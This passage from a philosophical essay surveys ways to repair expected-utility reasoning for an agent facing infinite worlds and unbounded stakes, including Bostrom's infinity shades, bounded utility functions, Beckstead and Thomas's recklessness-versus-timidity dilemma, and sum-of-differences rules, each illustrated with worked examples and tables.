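Hájek and Kenny Easwaran suggest repairing this by letting some other consideration break the tie when two prospects have the same expected utility, rather than concluding that they are equally good. Hájek suggests dominance, applied to every possible state, including those with probability 0. This makes heaven on all heads better than hell on all heads.

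Kosonen shows that the repair conflicts with one of the standard axioms behind expected utility theory. The axiom, *Continuity*, concerns any three prospects ranked best, middle and worst. It requires that some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, as long as the chance of the best is high enough. Kosonen's prospects are:

- best: $10 if an infinite series of tosses all land heads, otherwise nothing
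- middle: $1 if they all land heads, otherwise nothing
- worst: a certain loss of $10.

Dominance ranks them in this order. If each dollar is worth 1 unit of utility, a gamble that gives the best prospect with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p has an expected utility of −10 × (1 − p). Even when p is 0.999999, this is −0.00001, while the middle prospect has an expected utility of 0. So every such gamble is worse than the middle prospect, and Continuity fails.

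The agent with the button has the same problem if it lets infinite worlds break ties. If the button does nothing in a finite universe and tortures a million people in an infinite one, the agent refuses to press it. But if the button also pays one cent in a finite universe, there is no tie, so the agent presses it. Exact ties are rare in real decisions, so this repair would hardly ever prevent harm.

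We could give up Continuity, or apply dominance only to states with a positive probability. Neither would change what the agent does about the cent. To change that, the agent would have to give infinite worlds some weight even when its options don't tie in the finite ones, and then it would no longer be ignoring infinite worlds.

### Bostrom's Research Council

Bostrom uses the term "infinity shades" for the policy of ignoring every possibility that involves infinite value when making decisions. The policy has to apply however probable those possibilities are, because we can't dismiss infinite worlds as too unlikely to matter. Bostrom thinks it reasonable to consider an infinite world more probable than a meltdown at any particular nuclear reactor, and we don't want people to ignore the risk of meltdowns.

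In favour of infinity shades, Bostrom says that they may fit fairly well with our moral intuitions about what to do, since we formed those intuitions without having to think about infinite values. The shades obviously go wrong if our acts are closely connected to infinite good or harm, but perhaps that will never happen. Bostrom's main example is meant to show that they also go wrong in realistic cases.

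A research council has to choose which of two groups of physicists to fund. The Oxford group wants to explore a theory on which the world is infinite, and the Cambridge group wants to study one on which it is finite. The council thinks funding work on the true theory will do more good. On ordinary grounds, the Oxford application is slightly stronger. But a council member who wears infinity shades ignores every world in which the Oxford theory is true, and so votes for Cambridge.

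Suppose the Oxford theory has a probability of 0.6 and the Cambridge theory 0.4. Funding the true theory produces 10 units of benefit for people on Earth, and funding the false one produces 2.

| | Oxford theory true (0.6) | Cambridge theory true (0.4) | Expected benefit | Benefit with infinity shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund Oxford | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Fund Cambridge | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 10 |

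The last column doesn't depend on the probabilities. If the Oxford theory were 99% likely, the expected benefits would be 9.92 for Oxford and 2.08 for Cambridge, but a council wearing infinity shades would still see a choice between 2 and 10. It would also see no point in paying for an experiment whose only use was to show which theory was true, since it decides as if it already knew.

The benefits at stake in this case are finite and go to people on Earth. The rest of the universe matters only because it determines which physicists are right. The agent goes wrong because it discards a whole world when the only problem is with that world's total value.

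### Ignoring infinite influence only

The narrower form of dogmatism, which gives zero probability only to having infinite influence, would avoid the council's mistake. The agent could then fund the Oxford group, bet sensibly on the telescope, and refuse to press the button, because these actions all have finite effects even in an infinite universe.

But the total value of an infinite world may still be undefined, so the agent also has to evaluate the changes it can make instead of total values. Bostrom calls this the causal approach. If the agent can make one person in an endless line of happy and unhappy people better off by 1, it counts that as a gain of 1 and ignores everyone it can't affect. In the choice between A and B, the agent expects to save ten people with one act and one person with the other, whether the universe is finite or infinite, so it can rank the two acts without any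 undefined terms.

Bostrom thinks this is sensible but says it fits awkwardly with the idea that we should make the world as good as possible. The agent ought to help the person in the line even though the world's total value is undefined either way.

Physics gives the agent some reason to think its influence is finite. According to relativity, nothing we do can have effects that travel faster than light, and if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, only a finite part of it will stay within our reach. This evidence supports a low credence in infinite influence, but a zero credence is harder to justify because the physics might be wrong. Bostrom adds that even with a limit on speed, we could affect infinitely many people in an infinite universe that goes through endless cycles, or in one that stays much the same forever. If any of these possibilities has a positive probability,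 and we would change each of infinitely many lives by at least some fixed amount, the expected value of the changes we make is undefined.

The agent could decide to count only effects that reach no further than light can travel, even if faster influence turns out to be possible. But if physicists then found evidence that we can send signals faster than light, and that some of these signals would harm people beyond the old limit, the agent would have to disregard those people however strong the evidence became. Bostrom says this is "surely wrong".

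Alternatively, the agent could keep an honest credence in infinite influence but ignore that possibility when making decisions. This combines the causal approach with infinity shades. Bostrom considers it the only combination of the proposed remedies that might be useful if we don't think it matters morally where in space and time good and bad things happen, because we are less likely to *cause* infinite value than to live in a world that contains it. The agent will therefore make mistakes like the research council's less often. It will still make them when choosing between theories about whether we can have infinite effects, or when deciding how much to spend to keep open the chance of an endless future.

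### Infinitely many agents who choose alike

The narrower policy also depends on what it means to influence something. If the universe is infinite and matter is spread through it at random, it probably contains infinitely many exact copies of you, each facing the same choice. You can't cause your copies to do anything, but if you decide to save a drowning child, this is strong evidence that they make the same decision and that infinitely many drowning children survive.

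Under *evidential* decision theory, you choose the act that would be the best news, so those children count. Under *causal* decision theory, you consider only what your act brings about, so the only child at stake is the one in front of you. If you give an infinite universe a credence of 0.5, the expected number of children saved is 1 on the causal theory and infinite on the evidential theory. If every rescuer also ruins a coat, an evidential decision theorist has to weigh infinitely many lives against infinitely many coats, and the difference is undefined in ordinary arithmetic.

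For a causal decision theorist, then, "I might live in an infinite universe" and "I might affect infinitely many people" are separate hypotheses, and the theorist can reject only the second. An evidential decision theorist can't separate them so easily. Giving zero probability to choices with infinite significance would mean ruling out every universe with infinitely many copies of the agent, which is nearly the same as ruling out an infinite universe. If the agent ignores those universes instead, it is in the same position as the research council.

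Someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct has a similar problem. Suppose an agent is 99% confident in the causal theory, 1% confident in the evidential theory, and weights each theory's verdict by its credence in that theory. The 1% adds an infinite or undefined term to the value of saving the child. To keep its sums finite, the agent would have to be certain that the evidential theory is false, and few philosophers would claim to be.

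Bostrom suggests that an agent with infinitely many copies could look at the *density* of value, meaning the amount per unit of space. If there is on average one copy of you in each region of a certain size, and all the copies save a child, then the universe contains one more survivor per region. We can compare this finite improvement with the loss of one coat per region. But this approach works by giving the agent a way to assign values to infinite worlds, so the agent no longer needs to ignore them.

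## Bounding the utility function instead

An agent that assigns zero probability to infinite worlds, or merely ignores them, can keep valuing every life equally, however many there are. Another agent might instead give up valuing every life equally and adopt a bounded utility function, which has a fixed maximum and minimum.

### What a bound fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose no outcome has a utility above M or below −M. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the sizes of the terms in the expected utility add up to no more than

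p₁ × M + p₂ × M + p₃ × M + … = M,

since the probabilities add up to 1. The gains and losses are therefore both finite, so the agent has a definite expected utility under any prior, including the open-minded priors that cause trouble in de Blanc's theorems.

If an agent counts any payoff in the St Petersburg game above 1,024 as worth 1,024, the game has an expected utility of 11. The first ten possible payoffs contribute 1 each, and all the others together contribute 1,024 × 1/1,024 = 1. Raising the ceiling to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, raises the game's value only to 101. Bounding the utility function also gives definite values to the Pasadena game and Wilkinson's model of the future.

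A flat ceiling would leave this agent indifferent between payoffs of 2,000 and 2 million. To avoid that, the agent could use a curve that always rises, such as one that gives a payoff of x the utility x/(x + 1,000). This utility is 0.5 when x is 1,000 and approaches 1 as x grows, without ever reaching it.

A bound helps only with outcomes that already have a utility. Suppose the agent adds up the good and bad in a world, then applies the curve to the total. If a world holds infinitely many happy lives and no miserable ones, the agent can assign it the maximum utility, 1, which is finite and so no longer swamps everything else. Saving ten people and saving one have equal utility in that world, so the agent's choice between them depends on the finite worlds. But if the world also holds infinitely many miserable lives, there is no total to apply the curve to. A bound also doesn't define a value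 for a history that breaks off, or for a goal stated in terms of a discarded model.

A low prior would make worlds with undefined utility negligible if the agent could assume that their missing utilities also lie between −M and M. But the utility function doesn't justify that assumption, and the evidence doesn't justify a very low prior for an infinite universe.

### Savage, Fishburn and Continuity

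Savage treated bounded utility as a reasonable extra assumption. In 1970 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a proof that it already follows from Savage's axioms.

Kosonen gives a short argument of this kind from Continuity. This axiom also requires that a gamble between the best and the worst of three prospects is worse than the middle one if the chance of the best is low enough. An agent with unbounded utility can construct a St Petersburg game by choosing payoffs worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Suppose the best prospect is this game, the middle one is a sure payoff of 10, and the worst is nothing. Any nonzero chance of playing the game has infinite expected utility and so beats the sure 10, which violates Continuity.

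This shows that bounded utility is orthodox in decision theory, but it isn't a strong reason to accept a bound. Someone who thinks heaven is infinitely good already rejects Continuity. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) treat a close relative of Continuity as a mathematical convenience and see no reason a rational person must obey it.

### Christiano's proof

Christiano's impossibility proof doesn't use Continuity, or even assume that the agent has a utility function. It shows that an agent's preferences can't meet all of these conditions:

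- The agent never prefers one gamble to another and also the other to the first. In particular, it never prefers a gamble to itself.
- There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that the agent prefers an even chance of the next outcome, and otherwise nothing, to having the present one for certain.
- If two gambles divide into parts with matching probabilities, and the agent prefers every part of the second to the matching part of the first, then it prefers the second gamble. This holds even if there are infinitely many parts.

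Suppose an agent prefers a 50% chance of saving 3 lives to saving 1 for certain, a 50% chance of saving 9 to saving 3 for certain, and so on without end. Let L be a lottery that saves nobody with probability 1/2, 1 person with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on.

| Probability of this part | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nobody | even chance of nobody or 1 |
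| 1/4 | 1 | even chance of nobody or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | even chance of nobody or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | even chance of nobody or 27 |

1. Both columns describe the same lottery. In the second, for example, the chance of saving 3 people is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, as it should be, and the chances of saving nobody add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.
2. In every row, the agent prefers the second entry to the first.
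3. By the third condition, the agent prefers L to L, which the first condition forbids.

An agent that cares without limit about harms as well as benefits faces a worse version. Suppose a lottery saves 1 life with probability 1/2, costs 3 with probability 1/4, saves 9 with probability 1/8, costs 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, the results are

1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16, …

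If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is worse than nothing. If we leave the first on its own and pair the second with the third, and so on, every part is better than nothing. The agent therefore can't accept even the modest principle that a gamble is better than nothing if all its parts are better than nothing, and worse if all its parts are worse.

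Christiano considers a bound the easiest solution, but notes that the second condition only describes what the agent wants, so it isn't clear that we are free to reject it. For people who insist on unbounded utility, Christiano suggests that they stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, which would be a much bigger change than bounding utility.

We might also reject the third condition when there are infinitely many parts. Decision theorists developed such rules for finite cases, and they may need an exception for gambles that are better than all of their possible results. It then matters why people accepted the rules.

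### Paying not to know

Savage's *sure-thing principle* resembles Christiano's third condition. If you would prefer B to A whichever answer to some question turned out to be true, you should prefer B to A now. Savage's version covers questions with finitely many possible answers, but Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting it apply equally to questions with infinitely many.

Their example is Lin, who values every dollar equally, however many she has. She owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game, which is worth more to her than any finite sum. Somebody across town offers her $100 and a ticket to a second St Petersburg game, played with a different coin, in exchange for her ticket. Lin pays $50 for a ride there. When she arrives, she learns that the second game has already been played and that its ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than the $116 she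 would get, so she goes home without swapping and has lost $50.

Any other result would have had the same effect, because every result is finite, so Lin could have known before she set out that she would refuse the swap once she learned the result. If she does plan ahead, she loses money on a different offer. Suppose the other ticket holder is coming to tell Lin how Lin's own game turned out, and will then offer to swap tickets if Lin pays $100. Lin knows that she will accept, whatever the result is. She doesn't want to end up with a similar ticket and $100 less, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She has then paid to avoid learning the result, though she could have kept her ticket for free by listening and refusing the swap.

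Many decision theorists accept the ordinary sure-thing principle because people who break it get into the same kind of trouble. That reasoning doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. Russell and Isaacs remark that before you look out of a window, there is no finite list of the things you might see.

Their conclusion is slightly weaker than a bound on utility. The infinite principle rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, but it allows some things to be infinitely better than others. Maggie, for example, might think a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. She compares prospects by their chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties, so she would give up a certain trip to the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the aquarium. Her preferences satisfy the principle, although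 no ordinary utility function can represent them. An agent who satisfies the principle therefore avoids Lin's losses but can still be vulnerable to Pascal's wager.

### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas show why it is hard to find a comfortable attitude to large stakes. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After n swaps you have a ticket for 10ⁿ years that works with probability 0.999ⁿ. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each looks like an excellent deal. But after 50,000 swaps the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

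The table compares an agent that values every year equally with one that gives x years the utility x/(x + 1,000).

| Deal | Years | Probability | Expected years | Expected utility with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 99,501 | 0.98516 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.994 | 994,015 | 0.99302 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.993 | about 9.9 million | 0.99292 |
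| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻²¹ | about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ | below 10⁻²¹ |

The first agent accepts every swap. The second agent stops at deal 6 and would refuse the next swap even if the devil offered endless life instead of 10 million years. Its utility can't go above 1, so a 0.999⁷ chance of anything is worth at most 0.993021, while deal 6 is worth 0.993022.

The first agent is reckless and the second is timid. An agent who is not timid can start from a sure payoff and find a chain of deals, each better than the last, that ends with one whose chance of paying off is above zero but as small as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last deal is better than the sure payoff, so the agent is reckless. We can avoid both timidity and recklessness only by denying transitivity, which Beckstead and Thomas mention but don't favour. An agent that maximizes expected utility is timid about a kind of good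 if the utility of that good has an upper limit, and reckless about it otherwise.

Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call *infinity obsession*, preferring any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. A reckless agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some huge finite payoff to a sure century of happiness. An infinite payoff is better than the huge finite one, so the agent must also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite payoff to the sure century.

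Such an agent might behave quite normally today, since helping our descendants flourish could be the best way to promote both finite and infinite value. But its reasons would be odd. It would avoid smoking mainly to live long enough for somebody to discover how to give it infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would hardly count. Its behavior could also be strange in the far future. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and who can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for infinite value. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and keep searching even as they grow more certain that it will fail.

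### What timidity costs

An agent with a bounded utility function avoids this obsession, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that bounding has a serious drawback. How much an action adds to the agent's utility depends on how close the world already is to the bound, and that can depend on places the agent will never affect. If wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might add almost nothing to the agent's utility.

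The same effect can distort choices between gambles. Let n be a number of happy lives large enough to bring a world's utility very near the ceiling. Suppose a distant galaxy holds n happy lives with probability p and is empty with probability q, where q is less than a trillionth of p. In any other case, neither option creates any lives.

| | Galaxy holds n happy lives (p) | Galaxy is empty (q) |
|---|---|---|
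| First option | a trillion × n new lives here | nothing |
| Second option | nothing | n new lives here |

The first option creates a trillion times as many lives with more than a trillion times the probability. But it creates them in a world that is already almost as good as the agent thinks a world can be, so if n is large enough, a bounded agent prefers the second option.

In the *Lingering Doubt* case, the people of a future utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but their historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation forged the records to hide centuries of horror. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are genuine. Another would benefit only a few people by a similar amount, and only if the records are forged. If the records are genuine, utility is already near its bound, so the first policy adds almost none. A bounded agent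 may therefore choose the second policy, even though it helps only if a theory the agent thinks almost certainly false is true. Agents often adopt a bound to avoid this kind of long shot.

Agents with bounded utility functions can also be extremely cautious about ordinary gambles. Suppose you must choose between two gambles on the same fair coin flip. If it lands heads, you will live happily for 10¹⁰ years with the first gamble or 10⁸⁰ years with the second. If it lands tails, you will suffer for an hour with the first or an hour and one second with the second. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the upper bound, the extra second of suffering outweighs all the additional years.

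A floor on utility leads to results that are even harder to accept. In an example from Kosonen, one gamble creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. Another creates vastly more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. Close to the floor, extra misery hardly lowers utility, so the agent can prefer the second gamble because of the extra lollipop.

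A higher ceiling and a lower floor would push these cases further from anything we are likely to face. But an agent that values lives almost equally up to a ceiling of 10³⁰ is nearly as easy to mug as one with no ceiling. If somebody offers to save 10²⁵ lives, and the agent thinks there is one chance in 10²⁰ that the offer is genuine, it expects to save 100,000 lives by paying. A bound has to be fairly low to prevent this, but lowering it makes the other problems arise sooner.

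### Better for nobody and worse for somebody

Kosonen found another problem for agents that rank outcomes by total well-being and then apply a bounded function to the total. Such an agent sometimes prefers a prospect that is worse for one person and no better for anybody else.

Suppose the agent assigns utility t/(t + 1) to a total well-being of t. Alice can have a well-being of 1 for certain, or an even chance of 4 or 0.5. To be as fair as possible to the agent, suppose we use the same cautious curve to judge what is good for Alice. The safe prospect is worth 0.5 to her, and the risky one is worth (0.8 + 0.333)/2, or about 0.57, so the risky one is better for her.

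Now suppose there are other people whom Alice's choice doesn't affect. If Alice's risk would pay off, they have very good lives, worth 99 in total. Otherwise their lives are neutral, worth 0.

| | Others have good lives (1/2) | Others have neutral lives (1/2) | Expected utility of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice takes the risk | 4 + 99 = 103 | 0.5 | about 0.66 |
| Alice plays safe | 1 + 99 = 100 | 1 | about 0.75 |

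The agent wants Alice to play it safe, even though taking the risk is better for her and makes no difference to anyone else. This is because her possible gain comes when the total is already close to the ceiling, where it barely counts, while her possible loss comes when the total is low, where it counts a great deal.

A different curve for Alice's own good wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose Alice faces an even chance of gaining or losing a fixed amount of well-being, and the agent considers this gamble at least as good as no gamble, whatever the background total of well-being. Each increase of that size in the total must then add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility has no ceiling. If the agent instead considers the gamble never better than no gamble, then by the same reasoning utility has no floor. An agent whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor must therefore consider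 the gamble better than no gamble at some background totals and worse at others, even though the background makes no difference to how good the gamble is for Alice.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers try to avoid recklessness without bounding the utility function, by ignoring outcomes that are improbable enough. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this for the St Petersburg game. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon ignored chances below one in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. More recently the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested a threshold of one in 2 quadrillion.

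A simple probability threshold doesn't work, because when outcomes are described in enough detail, the probability of each one falls below it. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, in which the agent sets aside the very best and very worst results of each prospect, up to a small total probability, and uses them only to break ties. This view is still timid, and it is extreme near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability slightly below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability slightly above it.

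Small chances can also add up. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a great many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although the systems together would almost certainly have stopped it. Anyone who ignores small probabilities can also pay for something they could have kept for free, because combining gambles can push a chance they care about below the threshold for ignoring it.

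In any case, an infinite universe is too probable for any sensible threshold to exclude it.

### Any credence in an unbounded theory

An agent might accept all these costs and adopt a bound, but still not be certain that value is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even a little doubt can make the agent reckless again. They make three assumptions:

- Each theory of value that the agent takes seriously ranks ordinary prospects by expected utility.
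- The agent's own preferences do the same.
- If every theory ranks one prospect at least as high as another, and some theory ranks it higher, the agent prefers it.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight above zero. If any theory's utility function is unbounded, so is the sum. Suppose one theory gives x lives the utility x/(x + 1,000), while another counts lives, and the agent gives the second a weight of 10⁻¹². As the number of lives rises from a million to 10¹⁵, the first theory's contribution stays close to 1, while the second's grows from a millionth to 1,000.

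Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, reaches a similar conclusion and considers a reply. Perhaps a moral theory is a serious candidate only if a rational person could adopt its utility function as their own. If arguments like the one about Lin show that rational people have bounded utility functions, we can dismiss every unbounded theory. Baker answers that it seems perfectly rational to value each happy day equally and to be neutral about risk, so we can't be certain that those arguments succeed, and the unbounded theories keep some credence.

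The assumptions are easier to reject than the mathematics. The agent could follow whichever theory it finds most probable, which would violate the third assumption. But an agent with 51% credence in one theory would then completely ignore the theories that share the other 49%. Some philosophers deny that there are any interesting rules about how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is true. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result might be a reason not to treat moral uncertainty like other uncertainty.

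An agent that accepts the three assumptions could keep its utility function bounded by giving every unbounded ethical theory a credence of exactly zero. But this would again be dogmatic, this time about ethics instead of cosmology. The agent would have to rule out total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being without limit and is at least as respectable as the theory that the universe is infinite.

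### Are values up for grabs?

The philosopher Vann McGee showed that an agent with unbounded utility can accept an infinite series of bets that is sure to lose. Yudkowsky replied that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He said that he loves life without any upper limit, and that if the mathematics of decisions can't accommodate that, the mathematics should change. On this view, an agent that adopts a bound to keep its sums finite is wrongly changing its values to suit the mathematics.

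McGee also found it hard to believe that reason demands a bound. Russell and Isaacs report his point that, with bounded utility, you would have to prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of utter happiness if those years started late enough. They find that preference weird. They also discuss an imaginary Methuselah who says he would prefer any chance of extra life above zero, however small, to one dollar, as long as it was a chance of enough extra years. This sounds coherent, but it exposes him to losses like Lin's. Russell and Isaacs admit that they don't know what to make of the conflict.

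Even so, adopting a bound is less suspect than adopting a zero prior. Lin's trouble with decisions arises from conflicts among her preferences, so it is evidence about those preferences but not about the size of the universe. When two of your preferences conflict, you have a reason to revise one, just as you do when two of your beliefs contradict each other.

That defence is most convincing when a utility function only describes what an agent wants. If someone believes that the billionth life matters as much as the first, they are making a claim about ethics. Dropping that claim because some sums fail to converge looks much more like what the dogmatist does. They might keep the claim and let the bound reflect their attitude to risk instead. Beckstead and Thomas explain that in expected utility theory, utility can reflect this attitude as well as the value of outcomes. The billionth life could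 then be as *valuable* as the first, while the agent is extremely cautious about gambling for it. But the agent still makes all the same choices, including the one that is worse for Alice.

These arguments don't determine where the agent should set the upper bound. One agent might set it at the equivalent of 10¹² lives and another at 10³⁰, and they would disagree about many gambles. The dogmatist has the same difficulty in deciding how steeply a prior should fall.

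### What each repair costs

| Repair | Finite payoffs without a limit | A world of infinitely many happy and miserable lives | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero prior for infinite worlds | can still diverge | excluded | ever learning that the universe is infinite |
| Prior that falls faster than the stakes rise | converge | still undefined | believing good evidence of very high stakes |
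| Ignoring undefined worlds in decisions | can still diverge | left out | concern for finite harms in those worlds |
| Ignoring small probabilities | converge | left out only if improbable | treating combined gambles consistently |
| Bounded utility | converge | still undefined | equal weight for every further life |

Bounding the utility function is the best of these repairs for finite stakes. A steep prior also makes the sums converge, but only by distorting what the agent believes, and it fails if the agent gives any credence to a model like Wilkinson's. An agent with bounded utility can believe whatever the evidence supports, and its strangest choices arise only when a great deal of value already exists or is available.

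For infinite worlds, however, a bound does worse than a zero prior or a policy of ignoring such worlds, because it doesn't help the agent choose between saving ten people and saving one, as the other two do. The agent could combine a bound with one of those policies, but it would then have the drawbacks of both, and it still couldn't explain why saving ten people is better than saving one if the universe turns out to be infinite.

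## Extending values so that no world has to be excluded

An agent could extend its values so that it can compare infinite worlds, instead of excluding them, ignoring them or bounding its utility function. It could then give the infinite universe whatever probability the evidence supports, because doing so would no longer stop it from choosing.

### Adding up the differences

To choose between saving ten people (act A) and saving one (act B) in an infinite world, the agent needs to know how much better the world is after A than after B. Neither outcome has a total value, but the agent can compare them one person at a time and add up the differences.

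| | The ten people A saves | The one person B saves | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 each | 0 | the same |
| Act B | 0 each | 1 | the same |
| Difference | +10 | −1 | 0 |

The total is 9 in any order, since the infinitely many other people contribute only zeros. Tarsney and Wilkinson call this rule Sum of Differences, and almost every proposal for comparing infinite worlds agrees with it. The rule gives an answer only if the sum of the differences is the same in every order, or grows without limit in the same direction in every order.

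Lauwers and Vallentyne showed that the rule follows from three modest conditions, which Wilkinson (2020) sets out in *Infinite aggregation and risk*. First, a world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Second, if two worlds both have finite totals, the one with the higher total is better. Third, adding the same values to both worlds never changes their ranking. To apply these conditions to A and B, we can subtract the values in B's world from both infinite worlds. B's world becomes an endless row of zeros, and A's becomes ten gains, one loss and endless zeros. The totals are now 0 for B and 9 for A, so A's world is better, and adding the subtracted values back to both worlds can't change that ranking.

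Mark Colyvan proposed a similar rule for gambles in 2008, called *relative expectation theory*. The agent finds the difference in utility between two acts in each state, multiplies it by the state's probability, and adds up the results. Suppose the agent compares the St Petersburg game with the Petrograd game, which pays 1 more however the coin lands. The difference is 1 in every state, so the Petrograd game is better by 1, although both games have infinite expected utility. For acts A and B, the calculation is

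(0.99 × 9) + (0.01 × 9) = 9.

In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham states the theory only for outcomes with finite utilities, so the second 9 has to come from Sum of Differences. The answer would still be 9 if the infinite world had a probability of 0.5 or 0.99, so the agent gains nothing in this choice by giving that world zero probability.

### Where the differences run out

Under relative expectation theory, the Altadena game is better by 1 than the Pasadena game, because it pays 1 more in every state. But this works only if both games use the same coin. With two coins, a state must specify how both land, and the differences between the games are huge in both directions and have no definite sum. Meacham finds this implausible, since it shouldn't matter which coin we toss.

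Meacham's remedy is to ignore the states, order each game's payoffs from worst to best, and compare the worst tenth of Altadena's payoffs with the worst tenth of Pasadena's, and so on up. Altadena's payoff is 1 higher at every point in the ordering, whichever coins we use.

This remedy has a drawback, which follows from an example in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. Let Z be a St Petersburg game that pays 2ⁿ if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Two other gambles, X and Y, depend on the same tosses and on one toss of a second coin.

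| Second coin | Z | X | Y | X + Y − 2Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 | 2 |
| Tails | 2ⁿ | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |

X, Y and Z each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so it seems they should be equally good. Yet someone who owns X and Y always receives 2 more than someone who owns two copies of Z. An agent that compares gambles state by state therefore can't treat all three as equal. An agent that follows Meacham's rule can, but it has to accept that X and Y together are better than two copies of Z, although neither X nor Y alone is better than Z.

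Neither way of taking differences helps an agent decide whether to play the Pasadena game at all. Doing nothing pays 0 in every state, so the differences are the game's own payoffs, which have no fixed sum. Kenny Easwaran suggested in 2014 that we count only payoffs between −n and n, and then let n grow. The Pasadena game's value then settles at about 0.69. But Meacham explains that adding the same amount to every payoff of some other gambles can change whether they have such a value. Easwaran's proposal therefore needs amending before it can give every gamble a stable value. Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, conclude that neither relative expectation theory nor a rival theory by Paul Bartha solves all the problems.

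### People first or outcomes first

When an option is risky and also affects infinitely many people, the agent could calculate the difference between two options in two ways. It could calculate the expected difference for each person and then add these up, or it could add up the differences across people in each possible outcome and then weight the totals by probability. Both methods give 9 for acts A and B, but the methods can conflict in other cases.

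In Wilkinson's main example, humanity can adopt a new energy source. It will greatly benefit some group of people, but its pollution will then harm everyone who comes later, forever, by smaller and smaller amounts. Nobody knows how long the energy source will take to start working. The table shows how much better or worse off each person would be with the energy source than without it.

| | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/4 | Probability 1/8 | Probability 1/16 | Each person's expected gain |
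|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Next 2 people | −1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Next 4 people | −1/4 | −1/4 | 2 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Next 8 people | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 2 | 1/64 |

The pattern continues without end in both directions. Everyone has a positive expected gain, so an agent that starts with people's prospects adopts the energy source. But every column has a finite gain followed by infinitely many groups that each lose 1 in total, so every possible outcome is infinitely worse than doing without the energy source.

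Bostrom, Frank Arntzenius and Meacham have proposed rules that start with each person's prospects. Wilkinson rejects these rules because they can recommend an option that is certain to make the world worse. But someone who rejects the energy source must turn down an option that improves everybody's prospects. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that similar conflicts arise for many theories besides utilitarianism, and for many ways of handling risk besides expected value.

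### Counting outward

Sum of Differences also fails to rank two worlds if each is better for infinitely many people. Suppose one set of institutions would give an endless line of future people well-being of 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on, and another would give them 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on (the numbers are from Tarsney and Wilkinson). The differences include infinitely many gains and losses, so their sum depends on the order in which they are added. But the agent could choose an order, such as order of birth, and keep a running total.

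| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First institutions | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Second institutions | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Difference | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Running total | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The total stays above 0 from the fourth person onwards, so the first institutions are better by what economists call the *overtaking criterion*. To compare worlds that are infinite in space, the agent can count everything inside a sphere and let the sphere grow. Clement is better than Stormy by this method, because each extra island has three happy people in Clement instead of one, which adds 4 to Clement's lead.

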